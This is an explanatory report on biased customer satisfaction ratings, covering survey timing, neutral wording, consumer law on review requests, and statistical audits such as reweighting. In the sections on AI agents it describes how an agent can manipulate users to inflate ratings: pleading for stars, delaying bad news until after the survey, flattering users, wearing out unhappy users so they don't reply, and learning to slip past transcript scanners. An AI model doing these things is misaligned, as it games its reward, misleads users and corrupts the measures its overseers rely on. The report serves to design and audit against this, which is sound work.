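CMS allows the first contact between 48 hours and 42 days after discharge, and collection ends 49 days after the first attempt. A reply can therefore arrive up to 91 days after the patient went home. Such a wide range is a weakness because Bjertnaes's Norwegian estimates imply that a hospital surveying at 42 days would score about 3.5 points out of 100 lower on some scales than one surveying at two days. A firm writing its own rule should use the same delay for everyone it compares.

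The delay before asking for a rating should be long enough for most failures to appear. A hotel guest can judge a stay at checkout, but a person who receives code from an AI agent has to run it first, so asking after a few days makes more sense than asking at delivery.

People asked later are less likely to reply, as the Swiss hospital that surveyed patients at nine weeks found, and their memories are vaguer. The rated party may also object that a later rating includes problems it didn't cause, such as a bug that the user added. Asking about the result of the specific job reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. However, an early reminder can put off people who would have written anyway.

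### Wording the request neutrally

The draft guidelines of May 2024 contain an unusually detailed ban on steering patients, and the 2026 training materials repeat its main points. Hospital staff may tell patients that a survey might come and encourage them to fill it in. CMS doesn't let them

- wear buttons or put up signs that show "Always" or "10";
- suggest that the hospital will benefit from high scores;
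- say that the hospital's goal is a 10 from every patient;
- show patients the survey before they go home;
- offer any incentive for taking part.

Even a poster promising that nurses always listen carefully breaks the rules, because "Always" is the best answer on the form. The end of a customer's visit to a car dealership, as Matt Jones described it, would break most of the rules.

The ban also prevents some useful conversations. A nurse may not ask a hospitalized patient to rate the stay from 0 to 10, although a low rating might reveal a problem in time to fix it. CMS permits open questions instead, such as how the hospital could improve the stay. Most firms could manage with open questions, but they would lose a number they can track daily.

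Neutral wording must still make clear what each score means. Many HCAHPS questions offer "Always", "Usually", "Sometimes" and "Never" instead of numbers. If a firm keeps star ratings, printing what each one means on the form also removes a salesperson's excuse for explaining the scale in person.

Incentives need more care, and a payment from the platform for any rating is much safer than a gift from the seller. BEUC's *Turning Stars into Trust* (2025), a position paper from the European consumer organization, cites a Dutch case in which 69 of the 70 reviews of a packet soup came from people who had received it free. All of them recommended it. BEUC wants the EU to consider banning incentivized reviews. By contrast, Airbnb's coupon, which guests got whatever score they gave, lowered the average rating.

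### Sending it from a third party

In the second quarter of 2025, 18 approved firms carried out 99.98% of HCAHPS surveys, and 18 hospitals ran their own. An outside firm has no reason to skip a patient who shouted at a nurse, but it does have a reason to please the hospital that chooses and pays it. CMS therefore has to supervise the survey firms as well.

Some of this supervision is simple enough for any firm to copy. Survey firms must phone their hospitals' survey helplines at least quarterly, without identifying themselves, to check what patients hear. CMS's *Addendum to the HCAHPS Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0* (2026), which applies to patients discharged from July 2026, requires firms that survey online to send test emails to their own project staff at least quarterly to check that the survey arrives.

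People may ignore an email from a company they have never heard of. HCAHPS cover letters therefore preferably carry the hospital's letterhead, even though another firm mails them. The letterhead may lead some patients to give kinder ratings, but it should affect hospitals similarly and so matter little when CMS compares them. Hiring a survey firm may also be too expensive for a small shop, but its payment provider or booking platform could send the request instead, as Airbnb and Steam do.

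### Hiding which interactions the draw picked

A salesperson who knows which customers will get a survey can work harder for those customers or ask only them for a good rating. Hospital staff can't know whether a patient they are treating will be surveyed, because patients are selected for the survey after discharge. CMS also requires hospitals to keep the staff who cared for patients from learning which of them replied. This protects patients from awkward questions and makes retaliation harder.

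If ratings are anonymous, staff can't contact unhappy customers to put things right. Companies often defend named feedback for this reason, and a complaint that reaches the right person can be worth more than another rating. HCAHPS offers a partial solution. A hospital may add up to 12 questions at the end of the survey, and one of them may invite patients to leave their name and number, provided that it explains why. Patients who want a call can get one, and staff can read the other comments without names. Anonymity may be impossible in a small business, since a plumber who did three jobs that week can guess who gave two stars.

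### Keeping single scores out of pay

CMS doesn't endorse using HCAHPS scores to compare wards or individual staff. The questions ask about nurses or doctors in general, and the samples for a single person are too small. The salesperson in Jones's example received seven surveys in a month. If single ratings vary by about one star, the average of seven has a random error of about 0.38 stars, compared with 0.06 for 300. A bonus based on seven ratings mostly rewards luck or coaching.

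The best argument against dropping scores from individual pay is that it weakens the incentive to please customers. A manager can keep some of that incentive by basing a bonus for the whole branch on a year of randomly sampled ratings. Each employee then gains much less from pleading with one customer for a high score, though lazy colleagues share the bonus too. Team pay still leaves a motive to coach customers on their ratings. CMS pays hospitals partly on their scores and still needs its long list of bans.

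Car dealerships and car rental branches face the same problem. Enterprise Rent-A-Car has long refused to promote managers whose branches score below the company average, so a few unhappy customers can block a manager's promotion. Firms that attach such stakes to a score need a penalty for coaching that is larger than the possible reward. In an extreme case, Subaru sued over falsified surveys, but most coaching is a spoken request that leaves no record.

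J.D. Power's survey suggests that firms can detect pleading by asking customers whether anyone tried to influence their answers. Suppose a quarter of customers reply and one in five of those who heard a plea reports it. Each plea then has a 5% chance of being reported, and a salesperson who pleads with ten customers has a 40% chance of at least one report. Losing that month's bonus would not deter someone who was going to miss it anyway. At those odds, the penalty would have to be at least two and a half times the bonus, and a firm should not impose a penalty that large because of one report from a customer who may be angry about something else. Taking the score out of individual pay avoids most of this policing.

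### What consumer law says about asking only happy customers

These seven steps are good practice, but firms that publish their ratings also have legal duties. BEUC quotes an estimate that about 80% of online reviews follow a request from the seller, so the law on requesting reviews affects most of what shoppers read.

In the United States, a federal rule on reviews took effect on October 21, 2024, and courts can impose civil penalties for knowing violations. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the rule, write in their answers to common questions that it does not specifically ban asking only customers a business thinks are happy for reviews. They say that doing so could still violate the FTC Act, the older and broader law against unfair or deceptive practices, but add that their answers are not definitive.

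NADA, the association of US car dealers, is stricter and warns its members that such requests could break the rule itself. It argues that the rule exempts general requests to all purchasers, and that a request to a selected few loses this exemption. The staff reading seems more natural, because an honest review from a happy customer isn't a fake one. Losing the exemption still matters, because a business isn't liable if an employee who bought the product answers a general email with a false review, but it can't count on the same protection if it picked the recipients for their opinions.

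The rule does ban paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive, even if that condition is only implied. FTC staff give the example of a restaurant that offers a $5 coupon to customers who describe how much they loved their visit. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), a form letter for suspected violations of the rule, gives recipients five business days to describe how they will comply.

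The rules are clearer in the UK, where the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces a ban on publishing reviews in a misleading way. Its *Fake reviews* (2025) counts "encouraging just those who are satisfied to leave reviews" as cherry-picking, which may break the law. It also treats arbitrarily stopping and starting review invitations as a way of suppressing bad reviews, so the shop that paused its requests during a bad week would be at risk. Emailing customers in general to ask for reviews is fine.

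The CMA's *Reviews* (2025), a short guide for review sites, tells them not to collect reviews only from customers they know are satisfied, unless they clearly label these as testimonials. Sites must also not steer people into complaining privately instead of posting a public review, as review gating does. Fines for misleading practices can reach 10% of global turnover, according to a companion guide for businesses, also called *Reviews* (2025). In March 2026 the CMA opened investigations into five companies over reviews, including one into whether the funeral company Dignity asked its own staff to write positive reviews of its crematoria.

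EU law deals mainly with what happens to reviews after people write them. The introduction to the 2019 directive that updated the EU's consumer rules, published on EUR-Lex, calls for a ban on manipulating reviews, for example by publishing only the positive ones, and for traders to explain how they process reviews. Neither passage mentions asking only satisfied customers for reviews. A regulator could argue that selective asking is also manipulation, since it produces the same one-sided page, but the passages don't settle the point.

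Eleven online marketplaces voluntarily pledged in November 2023 to invite reviews even from people whose experience was not positive. When BEUC reviewed the pledge in March 2025, it knew of no public information on whether the companies were keeping it.

Most of this law protects people who rely on reviews when they buy, so it probably doesn't cover ratings that a company collects privately to train or test an AI agent. The company therefore has to adopt its own rules to protect its data.

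### Prompts that an AI agent cannot trigger

For an AI agent, the software around the model can carry out the first six steps.

1. The software records every conversation when it opens, before the agent can refuse or transfer it.
2. It treats a conversation as finished after a fixed period without messages, such as a day, whatever the agent reports.
3. A server then draws a random number, compares it with the ask probability and saves both.
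4. If the draw picks the conversation, the software sends a fixed question by email or in the app.
5. It stores the answer where the agent can't read it, and gives the agent no tool that can show, delay or dismiss a prompt.

The second point closes a gap in the OpenHands and Copilot Studio designs, where the agent affects the timing by deciding that its work is done. But a user may have forgotten the conversation by the next day, and a person who uses the app without an account can't get an email, so some developers will prefer a prompt inside the chat. They can still leave the draw to the server and use the agent only to report that the user has reached a pause, so that the question doesn't interrupt the user.

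The agent could still ask for a good score in its messages, so the developer also has to scan the transcripts. A search for words such as "rating", "stars", "survey" and "feedback" finds explicit requests. A second language model can look for indirect ones, such as a closing message that congratulates the user on a result nobody has checked.

If pleas are rare, most of the flags will be wrong. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations contain a plea, and the scanner catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the rest. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged conversations, about 8%, then contain a real plea, so someone has to read a sample of the flags before the developer draws any conclusion. The trend across versions of the agent is more informative than any single case. If the share of conversations with confirmed pleas triples from one version to the next, training is probably rewarding them.

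Subtracting points from the agent's reward for every flag is risky, because the agent would then gain by finding wording that the scanner misses, and the developer would lose its means of noticing the problem. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, filtering similarly pushed the booking chatbot towards less visible manipulation.

### Separating the action from the judgment

The seventh step is hardest for an AI agent because reinforcement learning needs a reward, whereas a salesperson can work without being paid for each score. The cautious choice is to use ratings only to compare whole versions of the agent, each on a random sample of conversations. The developer then gives up ratings as a training signal, but if one conversation in five is sampled and 5% of users answer, only one conversation in a hundred would have supplied a rating anyway.

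*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato et al., 2020) proposes a way to train an agent on feedback it can influence. In each situation, the agent independently draws two actions from those it might take. It carries out the first. A supervisor then judges how good the second would be, and training adjusts only the second action's probability.

Suppose an agent can end a conversation plainly or with a plea for five stars. Users would honestly rate the plain ending 4.0 and the plea 3.8, but hearing a plea adds 0.5 to the next score they give. The agent uses each ending half the time.

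| Ending | Honest value | Score when users rate the ending they got | Score under decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.25 |
| Plea | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.05 |

With ordinary ratings, the ending with a plea scores 0.3 higher than the plain one, so the agent learns to plead. Under decoupled approval, half of the judgments on each ending come from users who have just heard a plea. The extra 0.5 from the plea therefore raises both scores by 0.25, which gives the agent no advantage for pleading. The plain ending then scores 0.2 higher, as it would if pleas didn't affect ratings.

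The method assumes that the distortion is unrelated to the action being judged. Uesato and colleagues proved their result for a class of such distortions and tested the method in a simulated 3D world where tampering was possible. The method would fail if the description of the plea swayed the person judging it, or if hearing a plea made people more tolerant of pleas in particular.

Decoupling also requires someone to judge a reply the user never received, whereas a star rating describes the user's own experience. A chat app could show a second reply and ask how good it would have been, but few users would bother to answer. Paid reviewers could do it more reliably, though they know less about what the user wanted. They also can't report whether code they never ran would have worked, so decoupling deals with pleas for high ratings and strategic timing much better than with hidden failures.

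### What the agent can still influence

An agent that can't trigger a rating request may still learn that any conversation could lead to one, and when it would arrive. If the request always comes a day later, the agent can get better ratings by holding back bad news until after the request. Drawing the delay at random, say from one to seven days, hides the exact moment, but the ratings still won't reflect failures that take a month to appear. The agent can also flatter users or lower their expectations at the start, and random sampling doesn't prevent this.

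The agent can also affect who answers. In the earlier example with delighted, satisfied and annoyed users, a random sample gives the true average of 3.92 if 30% of each group reply. If the agent makes annoyed users give up early, for instance by wearing them out with questions, and only 10% of them reply, the average rises to 4.22. This happens even though the server still picks users at random and the agent does not alter the rating prompt.

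## Checking and correcting scores already collected

Neutral rules for requesting ratings protect only the scores that a firm has yet to collect. Someone who inherits a year of old ratings has to work out from the records how users were asked for them. Six checks can show whether the average is too high. Reweighting can then correct part of the error, but only if the firm recorded enough about its prompts.

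### Which interactions led to a prompt

For the first check, the auditor lists every interaction in the period, including the unrated ones. The auditor then marks those with signs of trouble, such as an error message, a refund, a transfer or a question the customer had to repeat, and compares how often a rating prompt appeared after these interactions and after the others.

Suppose an AI agent handled 1,000 conversations with the same mix of users as in the earlier model: 400 delighted (4.8 on average), 400 satisfied (4.0) and 200 annoyed (2.0). It asked 80% of the delighted users for a rating, 40% of the satisfied and 10% of the annoyed. If the signs of trouble pick out the annoyed users, the agent asked for a rating in 10% of the troubled conversations and 60% of the rest. A few dozen conversations of each kind would be enough to detect that gap. Detecting a gap between 40% and 50% would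 take about 385 of each kind. These samples can be small because the check doesn't depend on users answering the request.

The check misses problems that the records don't show. If an agent tells a user that a failed booking went through, the transcript shows no problem, and a log that omits refused requests hides those too. A gap doesn't prove bad intent, since an app that asks for ratings at natural pauses will rarely reach people who quit in frustration, but the score is still too high.

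### Which customers answered

The second check compares reply rates between staff members or agent versions. An unusually low rate may mean that somebody is persuading unhappy customers to skip the survey.

This rarely works for one salesperson. If a quarter of buyers normally reply and a tenth of those repliers now stay silent, the response rate falls from 25% to 22.5%. Detecting that difference between two salespeople takes about 4,500 buyers each. A salesperson with 28 buyers a month, which would produce the seven surveys in Matt Jones's example, would need more than 13 years to reach that number.

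The check matters more for agent versions, which also have enough traffic for it. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to two versions and compares the results. Yildiz, Safyan and Harper (2019), in *User Sentiment as a Success Metric*, showed that satisfaction scores can be biased even with random assignment, because the version can affect which users respond to the survey.

In the earlier example, the agent version that wears out annoyed users gains 0.30 stars without serving anyone better, while its overall reply rate falls from 30% to 26%. A little over 200 answers per version would usually be enough to make the false gain statistically significant, but detecting the drop in replies takes about 2,000 prompts per version. Checking only conversations with signs of trouble is much faster, because about 60 prompts to annoyed users per version would be enough to detect the drop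 in their reply rate from 30% to 10%.

### Asking a random sample neutrally

The third check is to ask a small random sample with a neutral question and compare its average with the existing one. The number of answers needed in each group is

**2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *g*²**

where *s* is the standard deviation of the ratings and *g* is the smallest gap worth detecting. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With a standard deviation of 1.1 stars, the formula comes to about 19 / *g*². The table applies it to some of the gaps from earlier sections.

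| Gap in stars | An effect of that size | Answers per group | Prompts per group if 5% reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | The success-triggered prompt in the first worked example | 48 | 960 |
| 0.33 | Surveying patients before they leave, not by post | 175 | 3,500 |
| 0.15 | Hotels requesting TripAdvisor reviews | 840 | 17,000 |
| 0.04 | Reviews written on weekdays, not weekends | 11,900 | 240,000 |

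A shop with 100 answers in each group can detect only gaps of about 0.44 stars or more. With tens of thousands of old ratings, the old average has almost no random error, so the new sample can be half as large, or about 420 answers to detect a 0.15-star gap.

The response rate may be below 5%. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) gives an average of 0.75% for online surveys, and at that rate 840 answers would take 112,000 prompts. It also warns that nonresponse makes separate surveys hard to compare, so the auditor should run the neutral request in the same weeks as the old one.

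The gap between the two averages combines the selection effect and the reporting shift. It is smaller than their true combined effect if unhappy customers also ignore the neutral question.

### Scores the rated party doesn't control

The fourth check uses ratings of the same party from another source, such as an independent review site. Different sites attract different reviewers, so the auditor should compare changes in the scores rather than their levels, as Gao and colleagues did with TripAdvisor and Expedia. This comparison uses four averages instead of two, so it takes twice as many ratings per group, about 1,700 to detect a gap of 0.15. The outside site may not be entirely independent, since the hotel group Karaman studied seems to have drawn complaints away from TripAdvisor by inviting reviews on its own site.

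Collecting a second score from the same customer avoids the problem of comparing different reviewers. On the online labor market that Filippas and colleagues studied, average private scores fell between June 2014 and early 2015 while public scores for the same contracts rose slightly. The same employers gave both scores, so a change in who was hiring can't explain the divergence. In a survey by the platform, 20% of employers said they had felt pressure to leave more positive public feedback.

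Where nobody else collects ratings, a language model can score every transcript, including those of customers who never gave a rating. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, used a model to score 8,880 support sessions at a consumer-goods firm. Customers had rated 537 of them. The model's estimates averaged 3.62 for the rated sessions and 2.91 for the others. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018), an earlier study of live chat, also found that rated sessions did not represent overall opinion.

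The 0.71 gap is uncertain because Hong and Potteiger could check the model only against customers who had left a rating, and few of those were unhappy. Both researchers also work for Dimension Labs, whose software produced the scores. They read 39 sessions that the model had scored at least two points too high, and in 23 of them the assistant was fluent and polite but had only partly done what the customer wanted. Such errors matter even more for anyone auditing an AI agent, because an agent that learned to sound successful would be scored too high.

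Transcripts are also a poor guide to individual customers' ratings. In *What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026), a study of 70,450 support conversations at a fundraising platform, a model's estimates had a correlation of 0.47 with customers' own ratings. The model identified 31% of the low ratings, and about half of the conversations it flagged as low had received low ratings.

### What customers did next

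The fifth check uses returns, repeat contacts and cancellations. These records cover every customer, whether or not they answered a survey, so large samples are easy to get. Detecting a fall in repeat contacts from 20% to 18% takes about 6,000 customers per group.

Customer behavior can also be misleading. Repeat contacts fall when an agent solves more problems, but also when customers give up on the agent. An auditor should therefore also look at cancellations, although these may come months later and also depend on price and competitors. Dissatisfied customers under contract may not change their behavior at all.

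### A rise in the score with no rise elsewhere

The sixth check combines the others over time. An auditor can estimate score inflation as Filippas and colleagues did, but using repeat contacts instead of written comments.

Suppose that in the first quarter customers who had to make contact again rated the service 3.0 and the others 4.5. With 20% making contact again, the average was 4.2. In the second quarter the average is 4.5. If the share of repeat contacts fell to 16%, the old relation predicts

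**0.84 × 4.5 + 0.16 × 3.0 = 4.26**

Better service then accounts for 0.06 of the rise, and the remaining 0.24 needs another explanation. The auditor can look for a change in the prompt, the survey's timing or the bonus scheme around that date. The 0.24 overstates the inflation if the service improved in a way that repeat contacts don't reflect, such as friendlier staff.

Trends in a self-selected sample can still be useful. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), 75.7% of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Anthropic's Claude were positive in October 2024 and 73.4% in November, out of 42,857 each month. The paper warns against comparing such rates with general traffic but treats the trends as informative. With that many ratings, chance can't explain the fall, but a change in who clicks the buttons could, so the trends are informative only while the way people come to rate stays the same.

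### Reweighting by ask probability

If the firm recorded the ask probability for every interaction, it can correct for uneven asking by weighting each rating by one divided by its ask probability. Each rating then also represents similar conversations in which the firm didn't ask for one. Assuming that everyone who saw a prompt answered, the weights in the example of 1,000 conversations are as follows.

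| Users | Ask probability | Ratings collected | Weight of each | Conversations represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delighted (4.8) | 0.8 | 320 | 1.25 | 400 |
| Satisfied (4.0) | 0.4 | 160 | 2.5 | 400 |
| Annoyed (2.0) | 0.1 | 20 | 10 | 200 |

The raw average is

**(320 × 4.8 + 160 × 4.0 + 20 × 2.0) / 500 = 4.43**

and the weighted average is

**(400 × 4.8 + 400 × 4.0 + 200 × 2.0) / 1,000 = 3.92**

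which is the true mean. The auditor doesn't need to know which users were annoyed, only the probability recorded for each rating.

The correction makes the average noisier. The 20 annoyed users determine a fifth of it, and the 500 weighted ratings are only about as precise as 286 equally weighted ones. If 5% of users had answered, a single annoyed user would determine that fifth. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) lists *clipping*, or setting a minimum for the probabilities, as one remedy. With a minimum of 0.2, the annoyed users' weight drops from 10 to 5 and the average becomes 4.13, which is steadier but 0.21 too high.

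### Users nobody asked

Reweighting cannot correct for a group that had no chance of being asked. If the agent never prompted annoyed users, the weighted average is 4.4. This rules out reweighting for most prompts triggered by success. For example, an app that asks only after a finished lesson never asks users who don't finish one.

The auditor can still work out how high or low the true mean could be. If the 200 annoyed users had all given one star, it would be 3.72, and if they had all given five, it would be 4.52. *Worst Case Resistance Testing* (2023) calculates how many missing respondents it would take to reverse a statistical result, and the same reasoning works for an average. Without the annoyed users, the firm has 480 ratings with a raw average of 4.53. Adding 128 ratings of 2.0 would lower that average to 4.0. Since 520 users gave no rating, the firm cannot safely claim to be above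 four stars.

### When nobody recorded the probabilities

Researchers who study recommender systems, the software that suggests films or songs, have worked on this problem for two decades. The ratings these systems collect are *missing not at random*, meaning that whether a person rates an item depends on the rating they would give it.

Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, studied ratings on Yahoo's online radio service. In 2006 they asked listeners to rate ten randomly chosen songs each, and compared these ratings with those the same people had given by choice. Four-star and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs. This was partly because the service played people more of what they liked, much as a success trigger prompts people at good moments. Listeners also chose which songs to rate. About 94% said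 they "very often" rated songs they loved, against 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about.

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied reweighting to such data. They distinguish systems that set the probabilities themselves, and so know them, from those where users decide and the analyst has to estimate them. One of their methods needs a small random sample. The probability that a user with a given opinion ends up in the data is

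**share of that opinion among collected ratings × share of all interactions with a rating / share of that opinion in the random sample**

In the example, annoyed users gave 4% of the collected ratings, half of all conversations have a rating, and a random sample would show that 20% of users were annoyed. The estimated chance that an annoyed user gives a rating is therefore 0.04 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 0.1, which is correct. A firm with such a sample could report the sample's average, but reweighting also lets the firm use the larger set of collected ratings, for instance to compare products.

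On the Yahoo data, Schnabel and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 5% of the random ratings. A recommender trained with weights based on these probabilities had a mean squared error of 0.99 on the remaining random ratings, compared with 1.89 for the same model without weights. In their simulations, weighting with rough estimates was never less accurate than using no weights.

Without a random sample, the analyst has to use recorded features, such as age or past use, to predict who answers. *Why We Read Wikipedia* (2017) did this with web logs for a survey of readers, and the results changed only slightly. The bias may have been small, or the logs may not have recorded what made people answer.

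Later methods, such as the *doubly robust* estimate, predict a rating for every conversation, then use the weighted errors on the real ratings to correct the predictions. Suppose a model predicts the delighted and satisfied users correctly but gives annoyed users 3.0 instead of 2.0. The predictions alone average 4.12. The 20 real ratings from annoyed users are each one star lower than predicted, so with a weight of 10 they reduce the average by 200 / 1,000, or 0.2, to 3.92. *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* (2024) explains that the method is unbiased if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. If the analyst also put the annoyed users' probability of rating at 0.2 instead of 0.1, both would be wrong and the result would be 4.02.

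Neither part helps if both miss the same hidden cause, such as a friend's recommendation that affects both the rating and the decision to rate. *PUID* (2026) sorts the remedies into sensitivity analysis, which tests how much a hidden cause could change the result, and data fusion, which adds other data. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) describes one method that adds unbiased data. A firm would again collect such data by asking a random sample of users.

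Some customers may already rate nearly everything. *Synthetic Nearest Neighbors* (2026) simulates film ratings from a few such "core users" and from ordinary users who mostly rate films they strongly like or dislike. A firm could create a similar group by paying a panel to rate every interaction, but paid panelists may not behave like other customers.

### Unhappy users who ignore the prompt

A rating exists only if the firm asks and the user replies, and the ask probability accounts only for the first step. Suppose 30% of delighted and satisfied users answer their prompts but only 10% of annoyed users do. The firm then has 146 ratings with a raw average of 4.50. Reweighting by ask probability lowers the average to 4.22, the same as random asking would have produced. The remaining error of 0.30 comes from the difference in reply rates.

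Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback on 10,232 chatbot answers, 62.5% of which were good. When the chance of feedback depended only on the topic, reweighting by topic brought the estimate within 0.2 percentage points of the true share. They then made dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. The raw share of thumbs-up fell to 26%, and reweighting by topic raised it only to 38%. Dissatisfied users respond more often in this simulation, the opposite of the example above, but reweighting by topic fails in both cases because the chance of responding depends on satisfaction itself.

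Within a topic, the firm observes how many users responded and how many of them were pleased. But it needs to know the share of good answers and the reply rates of pleased and displeased users. Suppose 100 conversations yield five thumbs-up and five thumbs-down. Half of the answers may have been good, with both groups replying 10% of the time. Or 80% may have been good, with pleased users replying 6.25% of the time and displeased users 25%. Both cases produce the same data, so collecting more of the same feedback would not show which one is true.

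Morandi and Viswanathan reached 55% by assuming that displeased users respond about two and a half times as often as satisfied ones. Their estimate depended heavily on this assumption. When both groups actually responded equally often, it was 12.5 points off, compared with 2.5 for the raw average. A firm whose unhappy users ignore prompts would move its score in the wrong direction by making the same assumption. Dellarocas and Wood had more information to work with in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* because buyers and sellers on eBay could both leave feedback, whereas most customer ratings come from one side only.

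The better remedy is to follow up a random sample of the people who didn't reply, perhaps by phone, and measure how their answers differ from those already collected.

### Shifts that survive reweighting

Reweighting does not correct reporting shifts. If an agent asks at a flattering moment and this adds 0.3 to every score, the weighted average in the example rises from 3.92 to 4.22.

Weighting can even make the effect of coaching worse. Suppose the agent pleads only with annoyed users, and each gives one extra star. The 20 coached ratings raise the raw average by 0.04, but they raise the weighted average by 0.20, to 4.12, because they carry the largest weights. This pattern is plausible, since car owners surveyed by J.D. Power reported more coaching after poor service.

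To measure a reporting shift, the auditor needs two scores from the same person. In the Yahoo study, listeners happened to rate about 1,700 songs both during normal use and in the survey, and the two sets of ratings agreed well. This suggests that selection caused most of the gap. A firm can collect similar pairs by sending a neutral question to a random sample of people who have already rated. If the differences between a person's two scores also have a standard deviation of 1.1, about 420 pairs would be enough to detect an average shift of 0.15. Some people will remember their first score and repeat it, which hides part of the shift. If the second question arrives after a user has run the agent's code, the difference also includes the effect of any failures discovered since, and the auditor can read the comments to tell whether those failures or a reporting shift changed the score.
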